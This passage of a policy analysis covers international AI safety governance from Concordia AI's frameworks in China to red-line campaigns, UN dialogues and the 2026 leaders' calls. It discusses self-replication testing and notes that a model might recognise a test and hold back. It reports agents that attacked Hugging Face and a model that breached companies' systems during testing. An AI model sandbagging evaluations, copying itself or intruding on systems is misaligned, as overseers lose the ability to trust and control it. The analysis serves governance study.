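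In China, Tse advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and is an expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for scientific societies. Abroad, he is on the steering committee of the scientific exchange that produced the Singapore Consensus. These posts help Concordia get heard both in China and abroad, but they do not make it equally accountable to both sides, as Guston and colleagues would require of a boundary organisation. A foreign ministry that distrusts Concordia's reports can only stop reading them, whereas the Chinese bodies could deprive it of much of its access by dropping Tse.

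### Reports in English

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* is an English-language newsletter for readers who cannot follow Chinese policy in the original. The four regular issues of September and October 2026 covered a regulator's warnings about loss of control and AI-assisted biology, a new version of the national AI safety framework, talks with the United States, and China's planned export controls. They also covered company news, including a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Concordia also publishes a longer review, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition came out in July.

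Its most quantitative work is a monitoring platform that tracks the risks of leading models, both Chinese and foreign. Concordia presented the latest results in Shanghai in July 2026. According to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, they covered 47 frontier models and identified four new problems:

- models can find flaws in software on their own, and might go on to attack it;
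- AI has begun to improve itself, which could produce behaviour nobody foresaw;
- agents are bringing AI into the software of banks, hospitals and factories;
- AI is shortening research cycles from years to days, so people have less time to review the results.

An evaluator can test for the first problem by giving a model a program with a hidden flaw. The third problem depends on what hospitals and banks install, which no test of a model can measure. The figure of 47 models therefore supports some of these findings much better than others.

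In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, it was reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports could be right, because a model that refuses more harmful requests can still become more dangerous if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards. But Concordia had just launched version 2.0 of the platform, and a change of method could account for some of the rise.

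### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

Concordia's main work with Chinese researchers is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. In the framework, a red line marks an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. The laboratory had already promoted yellow lines in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic testing for models below the line and stricter checks for those above it.

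Developers use these lines to sort models into three zones. They can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and authorisation, and a red-zone model calls for restrictions on deployment or even on further development.

In July 2025, a team at the laboratory applied the framework to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They examined seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. They found no model in the red zone. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed it for persuasion.

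The result on cyberattacks was reassuring at first, but a year later Concordia warned that models could find software flaws unaided. The test was also not independent, because one of the framework's two publishers ran it.

The two organisations have since issued version 2.0, which has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control probably now covers deception, self-replication and collusion, which the laboratory tested separately in 2025.

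### What changes when anyone can download the model

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. Version 2.0 mostly assumes that the developer stays in control, so in November 2026 Concordia and the Chinese company Z.AI published a companion for models with open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set thresholds by considering four things together:

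- the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what oversight;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in hospital software. If people can use it only through the developer's service, it may belong in the yellow zone, because the developer can check customers' identities, block some requests and close abusers' accounts. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public. A skilled team can then train the model to stop refusing and post the altered copy for less skilled people to download. The model may now belong in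 the red zone, even though it is no more capable.

Tse and colleagues would allow full release only in the green zone. In the yellow zone, they suggest releasing a model in stages or giving vetted researchers access first. In the red zone, the developer would suspend the release.

This part of the framework also brings foreign research to a Chinese developer. Tse and colleagues draw on the International AI Safety Report and discussed open weights at workshops in Paris, during IASEAI's conference, and in Shanghai, with the research non-profit FAR.AI. They cite experiments in which researchers restored dangerous knowledge that models had been made to "unlearn", even with the best methods, by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data works better because users cannot restore what a model never learned, although they can still supply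 the information themselves. In *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, Long and Wang (2026) reported for China's Science and Technology Daily that Sören Mindermann of Cambridge advised a Shanghai audience in July to filter out knowledge related to pandemics.

The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Tse and colleagues want assessors to weigh the four factors as a whole, without a separate test for each, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. It is also unclear whose resilience counts. A hospital in Shanghai may repair a flaw within days while one in Vientiane takes months, yet both are exposed as soon as the weights are public. A cautious developer would have to judge by the least prepared country, which could rule out many releases.

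Another difficulty comes from comparing a new model with those already available. Tse and colleagues argue that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same capability cheaply elsewhere, but they admit that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the risk would be 63 per cent higher after the tenth (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single release had looked alarming.

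They leave loss of control off the list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there, and they promise to revise the list if such evidence appears. This reasoning is less convincing. After an open release, nobody can switch off every downloaded copy of a misbehaving model, as a company could if the model ran only on its own servers.

### Has anyone adopted the framework?

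Z.AI has come closest, with its GLM-5.3 model. Citing the danger of misuse, it first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues use this as their example of a staged release. It shows that a Chinese company will accept a delay for safety, but three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI, so the company helped write the text that commends it. The release also came before the framework, and Z.AI may have had its own reasons for caution.

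Claims of wider adoption are hard to confirm. A Tsinghua University page lists the work by Chen and colleagues with the statement "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name the institutions.

There is a route into Chinese standards. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new national group on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its vice-chairs come from bodies including the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Both ideas fit the framework, but Zhou's laboratory was already working on early warnings before the framework appeared, so Concordia cannot take much of the credit for them.

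### The forums in Shanghai

Concordia holds a forum each July at the World AI Conference, the country's main AI event. Speakers at the 2024 forum included Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu (Concordia AI (2024)). Premier Li Qiang opened the conference in 2024 and 2025.

Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). Five national ministries and agencies organised the conference with the Shanghai government, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government reported in *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) that 1,568 experts attended, along with official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. These totals cover the whole conference, which had more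 than 140 forums on its programme, so we can infer little from them about who attended Concordia's forum.

That forum took place on the morning of 19 July. Concordia's newsletter lists five speakers, among others: Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, and the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open weights, self-improving AI, and global governance. State television, in a report carried by Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), counted more than 20 experts and decision-makers, including people from UN bodies and leading Chinese and foreign AI companies. The report did not name the companies or any foreign government. The organisers released five pieces of work covering technical tools, grading rules, emergency plans and a review of the industry.

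Bengio, Nelson and Gill all had earlier links to IASEAI. Concordia can bring people like them to a Chinese audience, but they belong to a small group that already meets in Paris and Delhi.

Press accounts do not reliably show which laboratories took part in the conference. HK01 identified one speaker, Jeff Wu, as a research engineer at Anthropic, which could suggest that the American company had sent a representative. Long and Wang, who covered a separate forum run by Shanghai AI Laboratory, called him an independent researcher.

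Chinese institutions with closer official ties than Concordia also run meetings. On 18 July, the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, held a closed-door dialogue on protecting critical infrastructure from advanced AI. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2026) was one of the hosts. Foreign officials would probably learn more about Beijing's position at such meetings, but Concordia's forum is a better place to hear Chinese and foreign researchers compare evidence.

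### What Concordia leaves out, and how to check the rest

Concordia has a regular place at a conference run by Chinese ministries, has written a risk framework with a state-backed laboratory, and advises Chinese industry bodies. A foreign non-profit would struggle to do the same, and Concordia has good reason to protect that access.

The choice of subjects may reflect this. All seven risks tested in 2025 concern malicious users or AI systems that act against people's wishes. None is specifically about a government using AI to watch or censor its citizens, though manipulation could cover state propaganda. The omission does not prove self-censorship, since the safety policies of American AI companies also focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But an American critic can raise state surveillance elsewhere without risking an organisation's future.

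Tse's Time magazine article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, which the newsletter reprinted in part, disputes the argument that America need not bother with safety because China doesn't. The argument deserves an answer, but it is also a safer target, since a Beijing organisation risks nothing at home by criticising Washington.

The newsletter is franker than those constraints might suggest. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of that year's World AI Conference, pointed out that some official plans were vague and that it was unclear how the government would carry them out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. That finding weakens Tse's case that China takes the most extreme risks seriously, so Concordia had a motive to leave it out. The same issue cautioned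 against making too much of an official emphasis on chemical risks, since it might only reflect China's leading role in an international workshop on them.

Readers can check much of this. Concordia often links to the Chinese original and an English translation. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated the main points of what appears to be the same think-tank report (Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). The Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduced a newsletter on similar subjects from an American non-profit. Comparing the newsletters can reveal a slanted summary or a document that one of them missed. Concordia's access is most valuable for learning what officials said in private, but its account is also hardest to test there, because comparing newsletters doesn't show what was said.

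### Cover for the state, or too little influence?

One worry about such contacts is that they help the Chinese government more than they help safety. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by outside specialists, called the 2026 conference a crucial venue for Beijing to promote its model of AI development. According to Tanner and colleagues, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. When a Turing Award winner and a UN envoy speak at such an event, they give it some of their prestige, whatever they say.

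Guests also cannot control how state media present them. The Global Times article *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident* covered a safety seminar held in Beijing the same week by another organisation, the World Internet Conference. A British guest called for direct dialogue between AI laboratories, and Global Times ran the appeal alongside an anonymous expert's attack on Anthropic and Western "double standards".

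The best argument against a boycott is that the conference would go ahead without Concordia's guests, and Chinese developers would hear less about the risks. State television's short report on Concordia's forum was about risk management and did not mention rivalry with America. If Tse is right that American policymakers use China's supposed indifference to the risks as an excuse to race, direct contact also lets them check whether China is indifferent. This argument depends on foreign guests being able to speak freely about Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.

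Outside expertise does reach Chinese policy, which partly answers the other worry, that nobody with power in Beijing is listening. But it mostly arrives through institutions that the state already trusts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, guided the national AI safety framework. Two organisations under the regulator published it, with help from technical bodies close to the government and from leading research laboratories. Concordia's partnership with Shanghai AI Laboratory therefore matters more for influencing policy than the number of foreign guests at its forum.

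Chinese regulators have begun to discuss some of the dangers that Concordia emphasises. By September 2026, its newsletter had reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology. Tse told Sixth Tone that he had also noticed more discussion of cybersecurity in China. But regulators had other reasons to worry by then, including break-ins by OpenAI agents that summer. A national standard that used Concordia's thresholds for open weights would be clearer evidence of its influence, because it would make Chinese companies hold back models that they now give away.

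## AI red lines, from scientists' meetings to the United Nations

Z.AI decided for itself when its GLM-5.3 model was safe enough to release in full. Since 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists has called for limits, or red lines, that governments, not companies, would set and enforce everywhere. The scientists first listed these red lines at a closed meeting in Beijing. Campaigners took a broader version to the United Nations in September 2025 and called on governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

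### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Beijing meeting belonged to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, the American non-profit behind the China AI Bulletin, organises the series. CHAI helped with the first meeting, and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the latest.

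| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | A call for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | September 2024 | How to stop developers crossing those lines |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend |
| London | By early June 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

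The organisers invite senior scientists and some governance specialists, many of whom attend more than once. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI, shows that Yao signed the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. In London, the participants drafted and signed their text during a three-day meeting. This process is quick and gives officials a short document with famous names on it. But the text records only what the signatories could agree on, and the organisers chose the participants.

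On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, another FAR.AI page. Being enthusiastic at a private meeting didn't commit the officials to anything, but few Western campaigners get such a meeting.

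IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the text from Beijing, has five red lines, which its signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

- **Replication or improvement:** an AI system must not be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless people expressly agree to this and help with it.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
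- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

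The Beijing list did not settle who would check compliance. In Venice, the scientists proposed that developers show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. They also suggested that countries make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards (Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). They wanted national safety authorities to sign emergency agreements and commit to registering models (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)).

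Concordia's Brian Tse urged governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to build consensus on international red lines, according to the organisation. The companies in Seoul promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but each could choose its own.

By 2026 the scientists' concerns had become more immediate. In London they warned that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They treated this as a warning about biological weapons and, later, loss of control.

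### How to tell whether a system can copy itself

The red line on replication seems the easiest of the five to test, because an evaluator can check whether a copy is running. The evaluator still has to decide how much help to allow the system. To spread without permission, a model would need to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, install and start the copy, and keep it running after someone shuts down the original.

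In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The team concluded that the models had crossed the red line against self-replication without human approval. But the weights were already on the computer, and the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, which arguably counts as approval. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for self-replication the following year, it put no model in its red zone. The two teams probably disagreed more about where the line was than about what models could do.

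A better test would score each step separately. If a model succeeds half the time at each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, it completes all four in about 6 per cent of attempts (0.5⁴). If its success rate on each step rises to 90 per cent, that figure rises to about 66 per cent. An evaluator who recorded only complete copies would have little warning of this increase in risk, which scores for each step would have shown earlier.

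A negative result is also hard to interpret. If a model fails to copy itself in all of 300 trials, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is below about 1 per cent. Suppose people use the model in a million sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 gives it a similar opportunity. With 100 opportunities a day, a success rate of 1 per cent would produce an average of one copy a day. The calculation also assumes that the model was trying to copy itself. A model that recognised the test and held back would look safe, so a negative result on replication is weak evidence unless the model has also stayed within the red line on deception.

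The self-improvement half of the red line is even harder to apply. The Beijing wording requires both human "approval and assistance", according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). In a laboratory where AI writes code to train the next model, a person may approve every change while doing less and less of the work. In July 2026, Concordia reported, based on its monitoring, that AI had begun to improve itself. Whether anyone has crossed the line depends on how much assistance the signatories meant, and they gave no figure.

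### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and CHAI organised it with 20 partner organisations. CHAI had a smaller role than the other two. Its Mark Nitzberg was an organiser, but the lead organisers were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, and the campaign's website now names only those two organisations as its managers. Russell signed the call and raised the subject as a keynote speaker in Delhi five months later.

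More than 200 prominent people supported the call at the start, and more than 300 have now signed, along with over 90 organisations. The individual signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and eleven former heads of state and ministers. Among those from AI companies are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Neither company signed, but Z.AI did.

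The campaign's definition of a red line is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its example prohibitions on people's use of AI are:

- giving an AI system authority over nuclear launches;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- systems that pose as human;
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children;
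- manipulation of whole populations with superhuman powers of persuasion.

Its examples of red lines for AI systems themselves are close to the Beijing list. They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people could not shut down after losing control of them.

The wider list helped to broaden the coalition. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the letter accusing the Bletchley summit of favouring distant dangers, signed this time. But the list also drew criticism from people most worried about catastrophe. In the online discussion *Global Call for AI Red Lines signed by Nobel laureates*, one reader was disappointed that the text did not mention extinction, and another thought the idea too vague for such a document.

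The signatories asked governments to have an international agreement on red lines in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Even if every step of the organisers' own plan had succeeded, governments would only have begun negotiating a treaty around then. The organisers hoped that the Delhi summit would endorse some initial lines, the UN's new scientific panel would write a brief on lines that inspectors could verify, and governments would define a list in Geneva in July. The year would end with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them.

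In the first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the same campaign organised all the workshops and had published its examples beforehand. One of these events was the Athens Roundtable, held in London in 2025. The contents page of The Future Society's report on it, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), also lists critical infrastructure and human rights.

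The workshops brought the problem of defining red lines to the right people. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries attended the roundtable, where closed sessions dealt with how diplomats could agree on measurable, enforceable thresholds. Segerie (2026) writes in a curriculum vitae that a later workshop with IASEAI at UNESCO reached consensus on the political bottlenecks, which were apparently easier to agree on than the red lines themselves.

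### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. Representatives of 170 countries attended, along with companies and civil-society groups. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, co-led the discussion of safe, secure and trustworthy AI with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister. The Partnership is a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found. At most AI summits, non-profits are limited to side events.

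A co-lead can shape a discussion but cannot commit a government. The role gave the two women a reason to keep pressing the UN afterwards. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026) argued that developers should release a system only after independent testing against agreed thresholds. They asked the UN for a common baseline built from existing codes, and for trials in which a few countries would test how their different regulations work together. They also wanted a trust fund to pay for participants with less money. Such a fund, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already has, would address a complaint the climate panel faced in its early years, that scientists from developing countries were missing.

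Costa Rica also proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the dialogue meets again in 2027, according to a United Nations transcript from July. Officials reading another country's report could then tell what its writers meant by "serious".

Shortly before Geneva, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, had proposed a way to judge the meeting. Sarin was the executive director of AI Safety Asia. They wanted follow-through to count for more than attendance, and said a successful first session would produce four things:

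- a short list of workstreams in order of priority;
- named people from different regions to lead them;
- a regular reporting cycle;
- a formal way for outside groups to submit evidence.

For the reporting, they suggested learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns examining one another's human-rights records.

They also asked for a permanent workstream on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission technical assessments. This was a change of emphasis from AI Safety Asia's 2025 report with Brookings, which had rated such risks only moderately urgent for Southeast Asia. Bąk and colleagues complained that policymakers in the region had barely begun to discuss them.

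By these standards, the Geneva meeting had at best made a start. The dialogue will meet again in May 2027, and the discussion of safety had named leaders. But two months later, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora described scientists and diplomats as working on separate tracks with no structured way to talk, and were still asking for a formal channel to bring the scientific panel's evidence into the negotiations. If a UN panel lacked such a channel, a small non-profit in Southeast Asia is unlikely to have had one either.

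### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in New York (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. They asked companies for mandatory tests before release and for enough access to let independent evaluators judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

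Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb also preferred that model but did not insist on a UN body because he feared that would deter countries (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). The leaders did not set any thresholds, create an agency or ask for a slowdown. Their text is also not binding (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

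Singapore was the only country from East or Southeast Asia among the early signatories. Leaders of another 11 countries, including France, Switzerland and Sierra Leone, had joined by late October, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The United States and China did not join.

Støre and Stubb then held an online meeting on 28 October with representatives of 22 countries and the European Commission. The most concrete proposal came from Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, who suggested that willing countries run a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. They would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and consider a wider framework only after seeing what worked (CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident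 reporting pilot*).

Most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers. Wong also wanted reports from users, because a hospital or bank may see a near miss that the developer never hears about and that no law requires anyone to report. Such reporting would follow the example of aviation. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* quotes Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, who explains that air-safety investigators try to find out what happened and prevent it from recurring, without assigning blame. An AI version would need similar protection for honest reports. That protection could excuse negligence, which is also a risk of Mathias Cormann's plan in Delhi.

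Wong also advised against starting with an elaborate international architecture, although the text he had signed in September asked countries to explore an international institution. The two positions are compatible if the pilot comes first, but a government that wants to avoid inspections could support the pilot and stop there. The meeting ended with an agreement that experts from interested states would continue the work, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Norway has since announced that frontier AI safety will be its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

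### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The closest thing to an agreement came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations as signatories. The civil-society signatories include AI Safety Connect and Bengio's research group LawZero. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The text was open to new signatories, which probably explains the difference.

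Developers who signed the declaration committed to having mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training. This resembles the Global Call's example about systems that people can't switch off, but it is weaker in two ways. The declaration does not prohibit building a system that might resist shutdown, and the commitment does not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models. The signatories also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents, but they did not name any prohibited behaviour or set a date.

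The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The campaign has achieved little of what it planned. Governments adopted guiding principles in Delhi. In Geneva, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora reported some common ground on mechanisms for governing AI, but no list of prohibitions. By early December there was no public sign of a General Assembly resolution on red lines or of ministers opening treaty negotiations. G7 leaders came closest, but on a narrow subject where hardly any government would have objected. At their summit in Evian, they called for coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material, according to Tanner and colleagues.

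### Did the campaign or the incidents move governments?

The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the leaders' call. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had breached three companies' systems during testing (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). News of the intrusion into Australia's health portal followed in September. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The leaders published their call less than two weeks later, citing both the break-ins and the warnings.

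Støre gave the same explanation, telling the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative responded to concerns voiced by people from AI companies (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The leaders recruited one another directly. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes of Støre messaging him (Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*). The company heads may also have influenced the initiative's content, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei had recently suggested giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

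Most of the proposals predated the incidents, which explain the date better than the content. António Guterres had backed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, as CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* acknowledged when it made the same demand. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers a closed session on preparing for AI incidents, which was held alongside the session on red lines and meant to build on OECD work. In Delhi in February, Cormann had recommended incident reporting while on stage with Singapore's Josephine Teo. By the time the leaders wanted proposals in September, campaigners, the OECD and others had already worked on them.

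A comparison between countries, of the kind Haas's colleagues used, gives the campaign a little support. The organisers name seven countries whose representatives attended their workshops. Three of them (43 per cent), Canada, Denmark and Singapore, signed the September call on the first day, compared with 17 of the other 186 UN members (9 per cent). But the sample is small, and governments that send someone to a workshop on AI risk are already interested in the subject. Finland and Norway, which started the initiative, are not on the organisers' list, though they may be among the twenty or so countries whose diplomats the campaign spoke to.

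However, the leaders left out the campaign's distinctive idea, a list of prohibitions. Their "capability thresholds" would trigger a meeting of states, which might not prohibit anything. The campaigners probably helped make international oversight a familiar idea, but the summer's break-ins and the executives' warnings did more to make leaders act on it. Segerie had wanted governments to act before a major incident, according to holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

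### Vague lines, weak checks and absent powers

Critics can fairly object that the campaign asks governments to agree to red lines but endorses no specific ones, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of its examples would be simple to apply, such as a rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, but others would be harder. One would prohibit a system that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, so the same system might be legal in a country with good defenders and illegal in one with slower defenders.

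The campaign replies that work on defining red lines has begun. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons started listing ways to misuse AI in March 2026, and AI companies already have internal thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, promises to halt development of a model that reaches a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This threshold is a useful measurement, but it differs from a prohibition because OpenAI decides both when a model has reached it and when work can resume.

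At AI Safety Connect's 2025 meeting in New York, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded to some people's fear that red lines would stop innovation. He said that unregulated development is not the same as progress and that AI could take many different paths (Communications of the ACM). His reply is fair for narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, which would not burden a software company. A strict ban on self-improvement, however, could stop laboratories from using AI to do their research, so whether a company objects would depend heavily on the wording.

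Verification is a harder problem. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which they could find and weigh, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. CeSIA accepts that data centres differ from nuclear plants but thinks some inspection methods would apply to both. These methods would work best during training, when a developer needs a large, conspicuous data centre, and worst after someone has published or stolen the weights.

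The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, as proof that rivals can agree on prohibitions. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. A prohibition without inspections can still be useful, because it makes violations shameful and gives other states grounds to respond. But it offers little protection against a government that thinks cheating would bring a decisive advantage, and many in Washington and Beijing think advanced AI would bring one.

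A red line may go unenforced even after a public violation if nobody has authority to rule on it. The attack on Hugging Face came close to the Beijing line on autonomous cyberattacks, because the agents acted without OpenAI intending them to. Whether they crossed it depends on whether the damage was "serious", and there was no court, agency or panel of signatories to decide that.

The great powers' refusal is the most immediate obstacle. The United States was already resisting international regulation when the campaign began, according to Fast Company's *Global leaders call for urgent AI regulations establishing red lines* (2025). A year later President Trump told the UN that his country would reject any globalist plan to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, ruled out new global governance structures. The campaign counts Vice President Vance among those who support binding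 international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with either statement.

Its organisers point out that smaller states agreed to ban landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017 without the largest military powers. The nuclear ban is a discouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A coalition on AI would have more leverage if it adopted the scientists' suggestion from Venice and required developers to show that their models met its standards before entering its markets. American companies want to sell in Europe, Canada and Singapore regardless of their president's views on global governance. But the coalition's members would have to be willing to go without the best models, and none has offered to do that.

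The United States and China have accepted one red line. In 2024 their leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because no president wants to give up that decision. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons might be almost as easy, because both countries have already renounced biological weapons. Amodei, who heads a leading American AI laboratory, proposed such a ban at the UN in September 2026, but the US government has yet to support it.

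## The International AI Safety Report and other expert texts for policymakers

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well known precautions work. It recommends no policy, although several of the scientists who chair or advise it also campaign for red lines, which are government bans on particular kinds of AI. Singapore and the United Nations have since produced expert texts with different authors and aims.

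### Who writes the report, and who has the last word

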